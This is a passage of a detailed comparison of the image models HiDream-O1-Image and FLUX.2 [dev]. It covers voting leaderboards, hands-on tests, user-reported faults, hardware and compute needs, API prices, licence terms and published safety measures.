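$$1.96 \times \frac{400}{\ln 10} \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{681}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

This gives ±6 for the full checkpoint, which fits the ±8 on the board. For Dev it gives ±11, more than the ±8 on the board. The discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison, because the 123-point gap is far larger than either margin.

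The two HiDream checkpoints are much further apart in the votes than the full checkpoint and FLUX.2 [dev] are. The full checkpoint would win 64% of votes against HiDream's faster Dev checkpoint. Someone who finds HiDream's Dev clearly worse than FLUX.2 [dev] would therefore agree with the voters, but that result wouldn't show much about the full checkpoint.

HiDream-O1-Image wins 47% of comparisons with FLUX.2 [dev], a respectable result for a model with a seventh of the total parameters. Few people would notice such a difference in everyday use.

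But this is far below what the preference predictor HPSv3 implied. HPSv3's 75% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 190 Elo points over FLUX.2 [dev], which would put HiDream-O1-Image near 1,190 on this board, level with OpenAI's best closed models. FLUX.2 [dev] leads in the actual votes, which is strong evidence that HPSv3 overrates HiDream-O1-Image's pictures.

The votes also differ in places from the results of the independent automated studies. Zhao and colleagues scored Z-Image Base above HiDream-O1 in both languages, but on the September board Z-Image Base has only 876 points, and HiDream-O1-Image would win 64% of votes against it. HiDream-O1-Image also came last for aesthetics in *WeGenBench*, far lower than its place on the voting board. FLUX.2 [dev] leads HiDream-O1-Image in the votes and in both studies, so it is more certain that it is ahead than by exactly how much.

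### Arena and Design Arena

Arena, formerly called LMArena, independently ranks models by user votes. On 5 June 2026, its overall board (Arena, 2026) gave a HiDream model under the MIT licence a score of 1,124 ± 7 from 9,370 votes. A Black Forest Labs model under the company's non-commercial FLUX licence scored 1,150 ± 5 from 58,707 votes.

That copy of the board identifies models by developer and licence, so the match to FLUX.2 [dev] is a fairly safe inference. The only other Black Forest Labs row with the same licence label has 1,069 points, which fits the smaller [klein] 9B. The 26-point gap implies that the HiDream model would win 46% of votes, almost the same as the full checkpoint's 47% on Artificial Analysis's September board.

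It isn't clear which HiDream checkpoint Arena tested. If it was the full one, two separate groups of voters reached nearly the same result. If it was Dev-2604, Arena's voters preferred FLUX.2 [dev] in the same month that Artificial Analysis' voters preferred Dev-2604. Arena's result is evidence against a general HiDream lead either way, but it supports the 47% figure only if Arena tested the full checkpoint.

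In June 2026, The Decoder's *Ideogram 4.0 drops as an open-weight model with native 2K resolution* reported that Ideogram 4.0 ranked first among open models, ahead of FLUX.2 [dev], on Design Arena, a voting site that focuses on design work. Only closed models from OpenAI and Google ranked higher. The article gives no position for HiDream-O1-Image, so the result doesn't directly compare it with FLUX.2 [dev].

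### Newer open models

Newer releases have pushed both models down the rankings. On the September board, thirteen open-weight entries rank above HiDream-O1-Image, although several are variants of the same model. Three rank above FLUX.2 [dev]: Qwen-Image-2.1 and two settings of Ideogram 4.0. Qwen-Image-2.1 is clearly ahead of FLUX.2 [dev], while the difference between FLUX.2 [dev] and the standard Ideogram 4.0 is within the margin of error.

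Cosmos3, the open leader in June, is also about level with FLUX.2 [dev] under the new system. HiDream.ai's closed successor, HiDream-O1-Image-1.5, has 1,020 points.

Qwen-Image-2.1 was still the best open model in two of Arena's categories in November. Arena put its score at 86% of the leading model's 1,422 in art on 29 November, and at 87% of 1,420 in commercial design on 21 November. These percentages understate the gap because an Elo scale has no natural zero. Qwen-Image-2.1 trailed by roughly 200 points in art and 185 in commercial design, so it would win only about a quarter of votes against the best closed model.

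Arena's June and November boards aren't strictly comparable either. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the rankings have included votes from image comparisons in its agent mode since 26 October.

Artificial Analysis' September leaderboard included no FLUX.3 models, and FLUX.2 [dev] was still the highest-rated Black Forest Labs model with downloadable weights.

### What voters can miss

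The new Artificial Analysis board uses only English prompts, so it doesn't test Chinese lettering. That is where HiDream-O1-Image has its most consistent advantage over FLUX.2 [dev] in independent tests. A designer of Chinese packaging could reasonably choose HiDream-O1-Image despite its lower rating.

Voters also see the pictures at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. If a model can only make larger ones, Artificial Analysis shrinks them. The votes therefore don't measure HiDream-O1-Image's fine detail at 2,048 × 2,048 pixels, which HiDream.ai presents as one of the model's strengths. Voters may also miss faults that are visible only at full size, such as faint seams between patches.

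Long passages of text in a picture are hard to judge at a glance. One prompt in the old arena asked for a paragraph of 50 words in an ornate baroque style. To compare two of these pictures properly, a voter would have to proofread 100 words, and many would probably choose the more attractive lettering instead. The new system's hints and minimum viewing time should help, but a vote still records only which picture won, so one misspelled word can count against a model as much as an unreadable paragraph.

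Factual errors are easy to miss for a different reason, since the voter has to know the right answer. The new prompts cover real landmarks, species and scientific facts, but a voter who doesn't know a bird species may choose the picture with the wrong wing markings because the light is better. Automated checklists can include such details, and FLUX.2 [dev] was well ahead on the culture-related prompts in *WeGenBench*.

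Some prompts have no correct picture. A sample on Artificial Analysis' *Luma UNI 1 Max*, a September page about another model, asks for nine people on a stage, half in black and the others in blue. Nine people can't be split in half, so any model has to break the instruction, and voters have to choose on other grounds. Arena warns that vague or malformed prompts can distort rankings and, after analysing more than 4 million prompts, argues that one overall ranking can't represent such varied uses. HiDream-O1-Image and FLUX.2 [dev] could well rank in the opposite order in some categories.

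The effect of HiDream.ai's prompt agent on the votes is also unknown. Artificial Analysis uses each open model's default settings, and the agent is optional, so the evaluators may have seen HiDream-O1-Image without it. Cosmos3 has an agentic entry with 993 points and an ordinary one with 986, a difference within the margin of error. If "agentic" means that a language model helps to prepare the prompt, these scores give a rough idea of how much such an agent might matter. HiDream-O1-Image would need three times that gain to match FLUX.2 [dev].

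## Hands-on tests and user reports

Reviewers and users look at HiDream-O1-Image's pictures one at a time, so they notice failures that average scores hide. A misspelled unit on an app screen barely changes a benchmark result, but it makes the screen unusable for a designer. These reports can't show how often a failure happens, because people post striking pictures and rarely count the ordinary ones. If one picture in twenty has a certain fault, someone who makes only five pictures has a 77% chance of never seeing it. Most of these reports also don't compare HiDream-O1-Image with FLUX.2 [dev].

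### Leiphone's five tasks

The Chinese technology site Leiphone published the most systematic hands-on test on 1 July 2026, in an article on why opinions of the model are so divided. The reviewer set five practical tasks but didn't state the checkpoint, the number of steps or whether the prompt agent was on. The reviewer also gave the 8B model's score on the Artificial Analysis board as 1,187 points, which was Dev-2604's rating, and so may not have distinguished between the checkpoints.

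One task was a poster for a sugar-free sparkling water in four aspect ratios (1:1, 3:4, 16:9 and 9:16), and all four came out well. In the 16:9 version, the ice and splashing water looked natural, and the slogans "0 糖也好喝" (tastes good even with no sugar) and "第二件半价" (second one half price) were both correct. The poster lacked a price tag and a shop logo, and the reviewer considered it good raw material but not a finished advertisement.

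In a four-panel comic about a Shiba Inu, the dog's red scarf kept its colour and position in every panel. The panels were parts of one picture, so each panel's image tokens could attend to those of the others. Keeping a character consistent across separate pictures would be harder, and the reviewer didn't try it. The comic had no speech until the reviewer explicitly asked for Chinese dialogue.

The reviewer then asked for a diagram of the water cycle for middle-school pupils, with arrows and short Chinese labels for evaporation, condensation, precipitation, surface runoff and infiltration. Four of the five attempts were correct, and one showed infiltration running the wrong way. With so few attempts, the 95% interval for the true success rate is 28% to 99%.

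For street scenes, the reviewer gave the model only a place, such as an old district of Shanghai. The architecture was mostly convincing. The Guangzhou picture had the city's covered arcades and a wet pavement, though the Singapore one looked partly like Hong Kong. But meaningless characters resembling Chinese kept appearing across the six scenes. A Paris café had "CAFE" on one sign and "OAMER" on another.

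The last task was a screen for a fitness app, with a training plan, calories burned, course cards and a navigation bar. The layout looked professional at first glance, but the calorie unit appeared as "kcal", "kcl", "kcs" and "kal", card titles reappeared as subtitles, and the screen contained broken faces. The picture for core training showed someone standing and lifting dumbbells.

### Requested and unrequested text

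HiDream-O1-Image rendered text well when the prompt specified the words, as with the stages of the water cycle and probably the poster slogans, although the article doesn't print the poster prompt. It did badly when a scene needed lettering that the prompt didn't specify.

The model's design may explain this. When the prompt contains a slogan, the image tokens can attend to the tokens that spell it, but if the prompt only asks for a street, the network has to generate the shop names and draw them at the same time. The prompt agent can choose the words beforehand, or users can write out the text of every sign in the prompt.

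This weakness may not be limited to HiDream-O1-Image. In *WeGenBench*, FLUX.2 [dev] drew wrong or unrequested characters almost as often. Leiphone didn't test FLUX.2 [dev] on the street or app prompts, so Leiphone's results can't show which model invents better signs.

The tasks also differ in how much text they need, from two large slogans on a poster to dozens of small labels on an app screen. *Five generation modes & nine diagram styles, end-to-end on a single GPU* (2026), a developer's illustrated tour of the model, suggests that the amount of text matters even when the prompt gives every word. The developer ran the uncompressed full and Dev checkpoints on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. The full model handled diagrams with five to seven labelled elements, but the lettering got worse beyond that. Dev consistently garbled short technical labels.

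Exact wording helped in those diagrams. A request for a tile labelled "API Gateway" reliably produced that label, whereas "the gateway service" led the model to paraphrase. The developer also advised against the largest image size, because labels take up a greater share of a smaller picture. Diagrams are therefore more likely to be legible when they are made with the full checkpoint and the prompt quotes each label and asks for only a few.

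### Faults that users found

Many users run compressed versions of the model to save memory. The usual uncompressed format, BF16, stores each parameter in 16 bits. FP8 uses 8 bits and Q6 about 6, so they round the parameters more coarsely. The table lists the set-up for each complaint, as far as users stated it.

| Fault | Checkpoint and precision | Settings | Later remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small squares across the picture | Probably full, precision not given | Probably 50 steps | Seam smoothing reduces them |
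| Tiles in dark areas and backgrounds | Dev, Q6 | Not given | Seam smoothing |
| Tiles | Full, BF16 | 50 steps | Seam smoothing |
| Waxy or shiny skin | Dev, BF16 | Guidance scale of 5 in one case | Switch guidance off |
| Little variation between seeds | Probably full, precision not given | Very short prompts | More detailed prompts |
| Badly drawn hands and feet in a difficult pose | Probably full, precision not given | Probably 50 steps | None reported |
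| Faded colours after editing | Dev, FP8 | 28 steps | Use the full checkpoint |
| Poor likeness after editing | Full, BF16 | HiDream.ai's own script | None reported |

The Hugging Face user realrebelai, in *tiling on Q6*, first blamed compression for the tiles, since the BF16 version of Dev gave similar pictures without them, but later saw tiles in the BF16 version of the full model. A Reddit post from the model's first days, copied by the Telegram channel rStableDiffusion, also describes small squares, sometimes over the whole picture. Compression may make the squares more visible, but it can't be the only cause. The model's output layer, which converts each patch to pixels separately, is a more likely cause.

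HiDream.ai's report omits the patch size, but *One of the First Public HiDream-O1-Image LoRAs*, by the developer Shimizu, gives it as 32 pixels, based on the released code. Seams can therefore appear at that interval.

ComfyUI's seam-smoothing block reduces these marks. By mid-May, Rebel AI, apparently the same person as realrebelai, had added similar smoothing to a set of ComfyUI blocks called *Rebels HiDream-01 Image Dev + Dev 2604*. Both are workarounds that change how ComfyUI runs the model but leave its parameters unchanged.

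Participants in realrebelai's discussion also complained about the uncompressed Dev model, and one said its quality was on the level of FLUX.1. At least some of the waxy skin may have come from the wrong guidance setting. One participant's software fixed the scale at 5 for Dev, although HiDream.ai runs that checkpoint with guidance off. Rebel AI later told users to keep the scale at 0 and warned that higher values, combined with heavy style descriptions, could produce harsh pictures with crushed shadows. Realrebelai thought the 50-step model looked far better than Dev, which is consistent with the large gap between the two in blind votes.

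A seed is the number that determines the starting noise, so a new seed should give a new picture. The user in the early Reddit post found that HiDream-O1-Image gave much the same picture each time when the prompt was short. The prompt "A café" produced a room in which every man had a beard. The user saw the same lack of variety in most recent models. Anatomy was a clearer failure. The model did very badly at drawing a seated man holding one foot with both hands, a test the user said leading models usually pass.

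Users disagree about whether Dev or the full model is better for editing. cocktailpeanut, in *HiDream O1 Full FP8 Support*, found that the FP8 version of Dev sometimes produced faded edits and the full model did not, which supports HiDream.ai's advice to edit with the full checkpoint. But a Reddit user, in a post copied by rStableDiffusion, got worse results from the full model with BF16 parameters and the official script. With the same photograph, prompt and seed, Dev reproduced the face almost perfectly, while the full model's picture looked as if it came from a cheap toy camera.

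One user judged colour and the other judged likeness, and they used different precisions. Even with a shared seed, a single pair of pictures is inconclusive, because each checkpoint turns the same noise into a different picture. Settling which checkpoint edits better would require testing several photographs with several seeds each.

Some complaints don't describe the set-up. Another post copied by rStableDiffusion called the model "utterly deficient" and demanded that Artificial Analysis explain its success in the votes, but named no checkpoint and included no pictures. It appeared shortly after the early Reddit post, so its writer had probably tried a checkpoint from 8 May, whereas the votes were for Dev-2604. The developer of the illustrated tour made a different mistake, crediting those votes to the unreleased 200B+ Pro model.

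### Software and fine-tuning

At release, HiDream-O1-Image worked only with HiDream.ai's own code, and the early Reddit user blamed some bad pictures on the lack of ComfyUI support. ComfyUI now has built-in support for the full and Dev checkpoints, each in compressed and BF16 versions, and Dev-2604 is available there as a LoRA add-on. In the Hugging Face discussion *Are there comfy version for the newer HD o1 2604?*, a member of ComfyUI's organisation preferred the LoRA over the complete Dev model.

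Installation can still go wrong. According to the illustrated tour, one set of FP8 files works in a ComfyUI add-on but crashes HiDream.ai's code, which can't convert the numbers. The tour also repeats HiDream.ai's warning against using version 2.9 of PyTorch, the underlying software library, because of a fault that affects Qwen3-VL.

People use LoRAs to teach a model a new style or character, and Leiphone counted their shortage among HiDream-O1-Image's main drawbacks. LoRAs made for Stable Diffusion don't fit the new architecture. rStableDiffusion's *Ostris/AI-Toolkit Supports HiDream O1 Training* reports that AI-Toolkit, a popular training program, soon supported the model. Users have to stop the program from storing text-encoder output, because the model has no separate text encoder.

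Shimizu wrote a training program from scratch, working backwards from the code that generates pictures. Its only loss is the squared error between the predicted picture and the real one. Shimizu used about 190 captioned pictures to train a LoRA with 44 million added parameters, about 0.5% of the model's size, for 2,500 steps. Shimizu found the base model "competent but soft and a bit generic". With the LoRA, the same prompts and seeds produced pictures with stronger lighting and a more polished anime style. Shimizu chose the examples and offers the LoRA on a personal platform, but the examples do show that an individual can adapt the model with a small collection of pictures.

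Shimizu trained at about 1,024 × 1,024 pixels to save memory. Shimizu found that 2,048 × 2,048 is only a default in HiDream.ai's code, although Rebel AI describes it as a size the model enforces. Users can choose other sizes if the height and width are multiples of 32.

### Praise, and comparisons with FLUX.2 [dev]

The early Reddit user was most impressed by how well the model followed long prompts. One prompt described seven figures in a tent, including a wizard, two guards and a chained warrior held by two orcs, and gave details of clothing, weapons and light. The user thought the first attempt was better than the competing models' images, although one guard's spear needed correcting. Those images came from earlier threads and included some made with Qwen-Image-2512 and Z-Image-Turbo. The user also found HiDream-O1-Image about twice as fast as Qwen-Image-2512 on the same graphics card.

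This praise is credible because HiDream.ai trained the model on long, literal captions. But it isn't evidence of an advantage over FLUX.2 [dev], which met more of the requirements in both independent studies of general prompts.

Hands-on tests of FLUX.2 [dev] tend to compare it with models other than HiDream-O1-Image. IMG.LY tested a group of models with identical prompts and three seeds. The group included FLUX.2 [dev] Turbo, a variant of FLUX.2 [dev], but no HiDream model. Wiro's *FireRed Image Edit 1.1 vs FLUX.2-dev* compares the two models on ten edits of the same photographs, with one attempt per model. In another post copied by rStableDiffusion, a Reddit user who had done much testing called FLUX.2 [dev] the best open model for keeping a face consistent, but didn't list the alternatives.

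FLUX.2 [dev] generates images from text and can also edit them from written instructions. These tests show it editing, and DigitalOcean's guide lists editing among its abilities. This contradicts Leiphone, which presents HiDream-O1-Image as the only open model that does both. Leiphone compares HiDream-O1-Image with Stable Diffusion 3.5, which needs an add-on for editing, and with Qwen-Image, whose developer offers a separate editing model.

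## What each model takes to run and what its licence allows

Apart from Chinese lettering, HiDream-O1-Image's practical advantages over FLUX.2 [dev] are its size and its licence. It runs uncompressed on a high-end consumer graphics card, and businesses can build on it without paying HiDream.ai. People who buy images through an API don't benefit from the smaller size, because the full checkpoint costs more than three times as much as FLUX.2 [dev] when bought that way.

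### What "8B against 32B" counts

Black Forest Labs lists FLUX.2 [dev] at 32B parameters, but that leaves out the text encoder. With the encoder, the model has 56B parameters, plus a comparatively small VAE. HiDream-O1-Image is slightly larger than 8B. *Five generation modes & nine diagram styles* gives the size of each 16-bit checkpoint as 17.6 GB, which is 8.8 billion parameters at two bytes each. On the page for a compressed version, *HiDream-O1-Image-FP8*, drbaph calls it a 9B model.

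Running HiDream-O1-Image's prompt agent locally adds 31B parameters to the model's 8B. FLUX.2 [dev] needs no extra parameters for prompt rewriting, because the Mistral model that encodes its prompts can also rewrite them. Black Forest Labs says FLUX.2 [dev] "benefits significantly" from rewriting. Users of either model can skip this step or use an outside language model over an API.

A billion parameters at 16 bits take up 2 GB. The table uses the nominal sizes and leaves out the working memory that generation also needs.

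| Set-up | Parameters on the user's machine | Memory for the parameters | Largest single part |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiDream-O1-Image, no agent or agent over an API | 8B | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| HiDream-O1-Image with Gemma-4-31B-it | 39B | 78 GB | 62 GB |
| FLUX.2 [dev], with or without rewriting | 56B | 112 GB | 64 GB |

FLUX.2 [dev] is seven times as large as HiDream-O1-Image alone, but only 1.4 times as large as HiDream-O1-Image with its agent. The last column matters because the parts run one after another, so a program can load the language model, get the finished prompt, clear the memory and then load the image model. Running the agent locally this way at 16 bits takes 62 GB of memory, almost as much as FLUX.2 [dev] needs.

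The agent for Dev-2604 is no smaller. In *Prompt-Refine-mirror*, a copy of that agent, harsh0024 describes it as a fine-tuned Gemma-4-31B-it. In *HiDream-O1-Image-Dev-2604 for Text-to-Image Generation*, HiDream.ai instructs users to start the agent as a separate server. If it keeps running on the same card while the image model works, the two take up 78 GB, nearly filling an 80 GB data-centre card.

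*Prompt-Refine-MiniCPM5-1B*, a 1B model distilled from HiDream.ai's agent, is a much lighter substitute that would take up about 2 GB. It expands short Chinese or English requests into detailed English prompts. It is unclear how much of the larger agent's reasoning it retains.

### Memory on actual graphics cards

The measurements in the table come from Hugging Face's *Welcome FLUX.2* (2025), drbaph, the illustrated tour of HiDream-O1-Image, and a user report by Fredtt3 in *Diffusers loads the transformer twice, causing excessive memory usage*. "Offloading" means keeping the idle parts of a model in the computer's ordinary memory.

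| Model and precision | Set-up | Graphics memory | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 [dev], 16-bit | Everything loaded, Nvidia B200 | 110–115 GB | Fredtt3 |
| FLUX.2 [dev], 16-bit | Offloading, Nvidia H100 | About 62 GB | Hugging Face |
| FLUX.2 [dev], 4-bit | Offloading, for 24 GB cards | About 20 GB | Hugging Face |
| HiDream-O1-Image, 16-bit | Everything loaded, RTX 4090 | 17–20 GB | *Five generation modes & nine diagram styles, end-to-end on a single GPU* |
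| HiDream-O1-Image, 8-bit | 12 GB cards, 2,048 × 2,048 pixels | About 10 GB | drbaph |

These figures agree well with the parameter counts. Fredtt3 first ran out of memory on an Nvidia H200, then saw 178 GB in use on a B200, and attributed this to the software loading the image transformer twice, from two copies in the download. The numbers support this explanation, since adding a second 64 GB copy to 112 GB gives 176 GB, and memory use fell to the expected range once Fredtt3 deleted the duplicate.

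In *FLUX.2 Image Generation Models Now Released, Optimized for NVIDIA RTX GPUs*, a post on Nvidia's blog, Fukuyama gives 90 GB for loading FLUX.2 completely, which is less than its 16-bit parameters take up. The set-up may have used an 8-bit text encoder, which would take 24 GB alongside 64 GB for the rest of the model, or 88 GB in total. Fukuyama also gives 64 GB for a mode that loads one part at a time, and reports that an 8-bit version cuts the requirement by 40%. That would leave about 38 GB, still too much for a 24 GB card, so Nvidia and ComfyUI improved the offloading of parameters to ordinary memory, although offloading slows generation.

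With enough ordinary memory, either model can run on a modest graphics card. Hugging Face describes how to run FLUX.2 [dev] with 8 GB of graphics memory if the computer has 32 GB of free ordinary memory. DiffSynth-Studio, which can offload parameters to disk, lists a minimum of 10 GB of graphics memory for FLUX.2 [dev] and 3 GB for HiDream-O1-Image. These amounts are enough to run the models, but possibly not at a comfortable speed.

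Most home users will find the comparison on a 24 GB card, such as the RTX 4090, most useful. HiDream-O1-Image fits at 16 bits, while FLUX.2 [dev] fits only at 4 bits with offloading, or with its text encoder on a remote server. Rounding parameters to 4 bits can change the pictures, and neither the blind votes nor the independent studies report results for a 4-bit FLUX.2 [dev], so FLUX.2 [dev]'s lead in those tests may be smaller on a home computer. On a 12 GB card, HiDream-O1-Image also needs compression. Pinokio's *Run HiDream-o1-image with Low VRAM (10GB)* packages the 8-bit version with HiDream.ai's own web interface, and its VRAM figure of around 10 GB matches drbaph's.

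Fine-tuning needs more memory than generating images. To save memory, Hugging Face's recipe for training a LoRA on FLUX.2 [dev] uses 8-bit arithmetic, sends prompts to a remote text encoder, and compresses the training images in advance so that the VAE doesn't have to stay in GPU memory.

### Work and time per image

A transformer performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. With $P$ parameters, $N$ image tokens and $R$ runs of the network, one picture therefore takes about

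$$C \approx 2PNR$$

operations. The full HiDream checkpoint needs 100 runs, two for each step because of guidance, and Dev needs 28. FLUX.2 [dev] has guidance built in and needs 50 runs, or 28 with the shorter setting.

HiDream-O1-Image also uses fewer tokens per picture. Its patches are 32 pixels wide, so a 1,024 × 1,024 picture has 1,024 tokens. FLUX.2's VAE produces one set of numbers for each block of 16 × 16 pixels, so with one token per block, the same picture has 4,096.

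| Model | Parameters per run | Runs | Image tokens | Operations, in trillions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiDream-O1-Image | 8B | 100 | 1,024 | 1,600 |
| HiDream-O1-Image-Dev | 8B | 28 | 1,024 | 460 |
| FLUX.2 [dev], 50 steps | 32B | 50 | 4,096 | 13,100 |
| FLUX.2 [dev], 28 steps | 32B | 28 | 4,096 | 7,300 |

By this estimate, FLUX.2 [dev] needs eight times as much computation as the full HiDream checkpoint at 50 steps. HiDream's smaller network accounts for only a factor of two, because guidance cancels half the saving, and its larger patches account for the other factor of four. At HiDream.ai's default size of 2,048 × 2,048 pixels, the full checkpoint needs about 6,600 trillion operations, half of what FLUX.2 [dev] needs for a picture with a quarter as many pixels.

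The estimate leaves out the prompt's tokens, the comparisons between tokens, FLUX.2's text encoder and VAE, and the prompt agent. The agent is a language model that reads all its parameters for each token it writes, so a long chain of thought can take a while even though it involves little arithmetic.

Measured times are too scattered to confirm the ratio. On an RTX 4090, the tour's developer found Dev about twice as fast as the full checkpoint, though the number of runs would suggest 3.6 times. The developer published no times in seconds, but estimates that generation is about 15% slower without FlashAttention, an optional library that speeds up attention.

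Reported generation times for FLUX.2 [dev] vary widely. Fredtt3's B200 took from 17 seconds to more than two minutes per picture while the duplicate was in memory. Zhao and colleagues measured 63 GPU-seconds per megapixel in their benchmark. Pruna AI, a company that sells faster versions of models, got FLUX.2 [dev] down to about 2.5 seconds on one H100 by compressing the parameters, reusing results from earlier steps and compiling the code for the card, among other changes. A well-tuned FLUX.2 [dev] could therefore easily be faster than HiDream-O1-Image in its standard software. Only a test on the same card with comparable tuning would show which model is quicker.

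### Prices that don't follow size

Artificial Analysis listed the following API prices in late September 2026, for pictures of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels at each model's default settings.

| Model | Price per 1,000 images |
|---|---|
| HiDream-O1-Image | $40 |
| HiDream-O1-Image-Dev | $5 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | $12 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] Turbo | $8 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] Flash | $5 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B | $15 |

A model's size is evidently a poor guide to its price. The full HiDream checkpoint costs eight times as much as HiDream's Dev checkpoint, which has the same number of parameters and does a little over a quarter of the computation. FLUX.2 [klein] 9B costs more than FLUX.2 [dev], although it is much smaller.

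A seller's price also has to cover idle machines, staff and profit. Computing costs depend heavily on the software. Suppose an H100 rents for $3 an hour. At Pruna AI's 2.5 seconds per picture, 1,000 pictures take 42 minutes and cost about $2. At the 63 GPU-seconds per megapixel that Zhao and colleagues measured, they would take more than 18 hours and cost about $55. The listed $12 lies between the two, so a host needs a fairly well-optimised version to make money at that price.

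Competition probably helps keep the price of FLUX.2 [dev] low. Black Forest Labs named seven companies that offered it through their own APIs at launch, including Fal, Replicate and Cloudflare. Fal also made the Turbo and Flash versions, and voters rated Turbo as highly as the original.

According to its footnote, Artificial Analysis lists the price on the model creator's own API. The MIT licence allows any company to host HiDream-O1-Image, so a cheaper host could exist without being listed. The $12 listed for FLUX.2 [dev] may instead be a partner's price, since Black Forest Labs sent API users to its partners at launch.

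### Selling a service, changing the model and using the pictures

HiDream.ai released HiDream-O1-Image and its code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell copies of them, provided they keep the copyright and licence notice. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1*, which covers every model named FLUX.x [dev], permits much less.

| Use | HiDream-O1-Image | FLUX.2 [dev] |
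|---|---|---|
| Running a paid service | Allowed | Needs a commercial licence |
| Running a free service for the public | Allowed | Generally needs a commercial licence |
| Fine-tuning the model and sharing the result | Allowed, with the notice | Non-commercial only, under the same licence |
| Selling the pictures | Allowed | Allowed, but the wording conflicts |
| Training a competing model on the pictures | No restriction in the licence | Forbidden |

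Even a free service may breach the FLUX.2 [dev] licence, which excludes any use that involves direct contact with end users or affects them. A company may test the model internally or use it for non-commercial research. A hobbyist may fine-tune it and give the result away if they include a copy of the licence, an attribution notice and a statement that the model has been changed.

The rules on pictures the model generates are less clear. One clause permits any use of them, including commercial use, unless the licence expressly prohibits it. A later clause prohibits commercial use of "any data produced by the FLUX Model". Black Forest Labs lists commercial use of the pictures among the model's features on its page for FLUX.2 [dev], so the company evidently means to allow it.

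The FLUX.2 [dev] licence lets people sell pictures, but it limits personal use of the model to activities unconnected with business or employment, and rules out any payment that arises from using the model. A designer who runs the model to make a client's poster therefore seems to need a commercial licence. VentureBeat also reported at the launch that any commercial use of the downloadable model requires a licence from Black Forest Labs.

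Companies can buy a commercial licence for FLUX.2 [dev]. Under Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms*, customers pay in advance, by subscription, or both, and those who want to offer the model to their own users through an API have to negotiate with the sales department. Black Forest Labs can end the non-commercial licence at any time by giving notice, and it ends automatically if the user breaks its terms. The MIT licence, which covers HiDream-O1-Image, has no termination clause.

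The European Open Source AI Index (2026) notes that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, has not approved the FLUX.2 [dev] licence. The Initiative has approved the MIT licence. Businesses that want a FLUX.2 model on permissive terms can use the smaller [klein] 4B, which Black Forest Labs released under Apache 2.0. The FLUX.2 VAE is also under Apache 2.0, but the [klein] 9B model has the non-commercial licence.

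Users may also have to accept terms beyond HiDream.ai's licence. The model card, *HiDream-O1-Image*, tells users to accept Google's Gemma licence before they download the agent for the full and Dev checkpoints. The agent for Dev-2604 carries an MIT label, according to harsh0024, but HiDream.ai built it from the same Gemma model, so Google's terms may still apply. Users who call an outside language model instead of the agent accept its provider's terms and send their prompts to that provider.

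Neither HiDream-O1-Image's model card nor its technical report gives the licence terms of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the model HiDream.ai started from. The page for HiDream.ai's earlier editing model, *HiDream-E1-Full*, does name the licence of each borrowed component, including Meta's Llama 3.1 Community License. A company can't pass on rights it doesn't hold, so anyone planning to sell a product based on HiDream-O1-Image should also read Qwen3-VL's licence.

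### Safeguards

Black Forest Labs describes many precautions it took with FLUX.2 [dev], mainly against child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people made without their consent. It filtered the training data with help from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child sexual abuse material online. It then fine-tuned the model in several rounds to suppress abusive images that users might still try to generate. Outside testers attacked successive checkpoints using text prompts, single uploaded images and multiple uploaded images, and the company used their findings for further fine-tuning.

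Before Black Forest Labs released FLUX.2 [dev], an outside evaluator tested the final checkpoint and compared it with other open-weight models, using about 2,800 prompts in total. The company reports that FLUX.2 [dev] resisted harmful requests better than the leading alternatives, but it doesn't name the evaluator or say how many prompts succeeded, so readers can't judge the size of the advantage. The test can't have included HiDream-O1-Image, which HiDream.ai released more than five months later.

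The download also contains filters for prompts and finished pictures, and sample code that can add an invisible watermark. Users have to run filters or check the pictures themselves, and Black Forest Labs may contact known operators at random to verify that they do. The paid licence imposes the same duty.

These measures depend largely on the cooperation of whoever has the parameters. A user can delete the filters, leave out the watermark, or weaken the safety training with further fine-tuning. The licence forbids circumventing the protections, which gives Black Forest Labs grounds for a takedown request but doesn't prevent anyone from doing it.

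HiDream.ai has published far less about safety. In the technical report, Cai and colleagues describe safety measures only for the training data. They filtered out inappropriate images and removed samples whose captions matched a list of sensitive terms. None of the reinforcement learning rewards covers safety.

Neither the report nor the model card describes any safety testing by HiDream.ai or outsiders before release, though the company may have tested the model privately. The card has no section on risks, and its listed image-generation options include no content filter or watermark. HiDream.ai did tell users on its HiDream-E1-Full page not to create illegal or harmful material.

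The lack of published tests matters more because HiDream-O1-Image also works from photographs of real people. The model card's examples include changing a person's clothes using reference pictures, with a separate image to set the pose. Black Forest Labs had outside testers check how FLUX.2 [dev] could be abused with this kind of input. A business that offers HiDream-O1-Image to the public has to find or build its own filters and do that testing itself.
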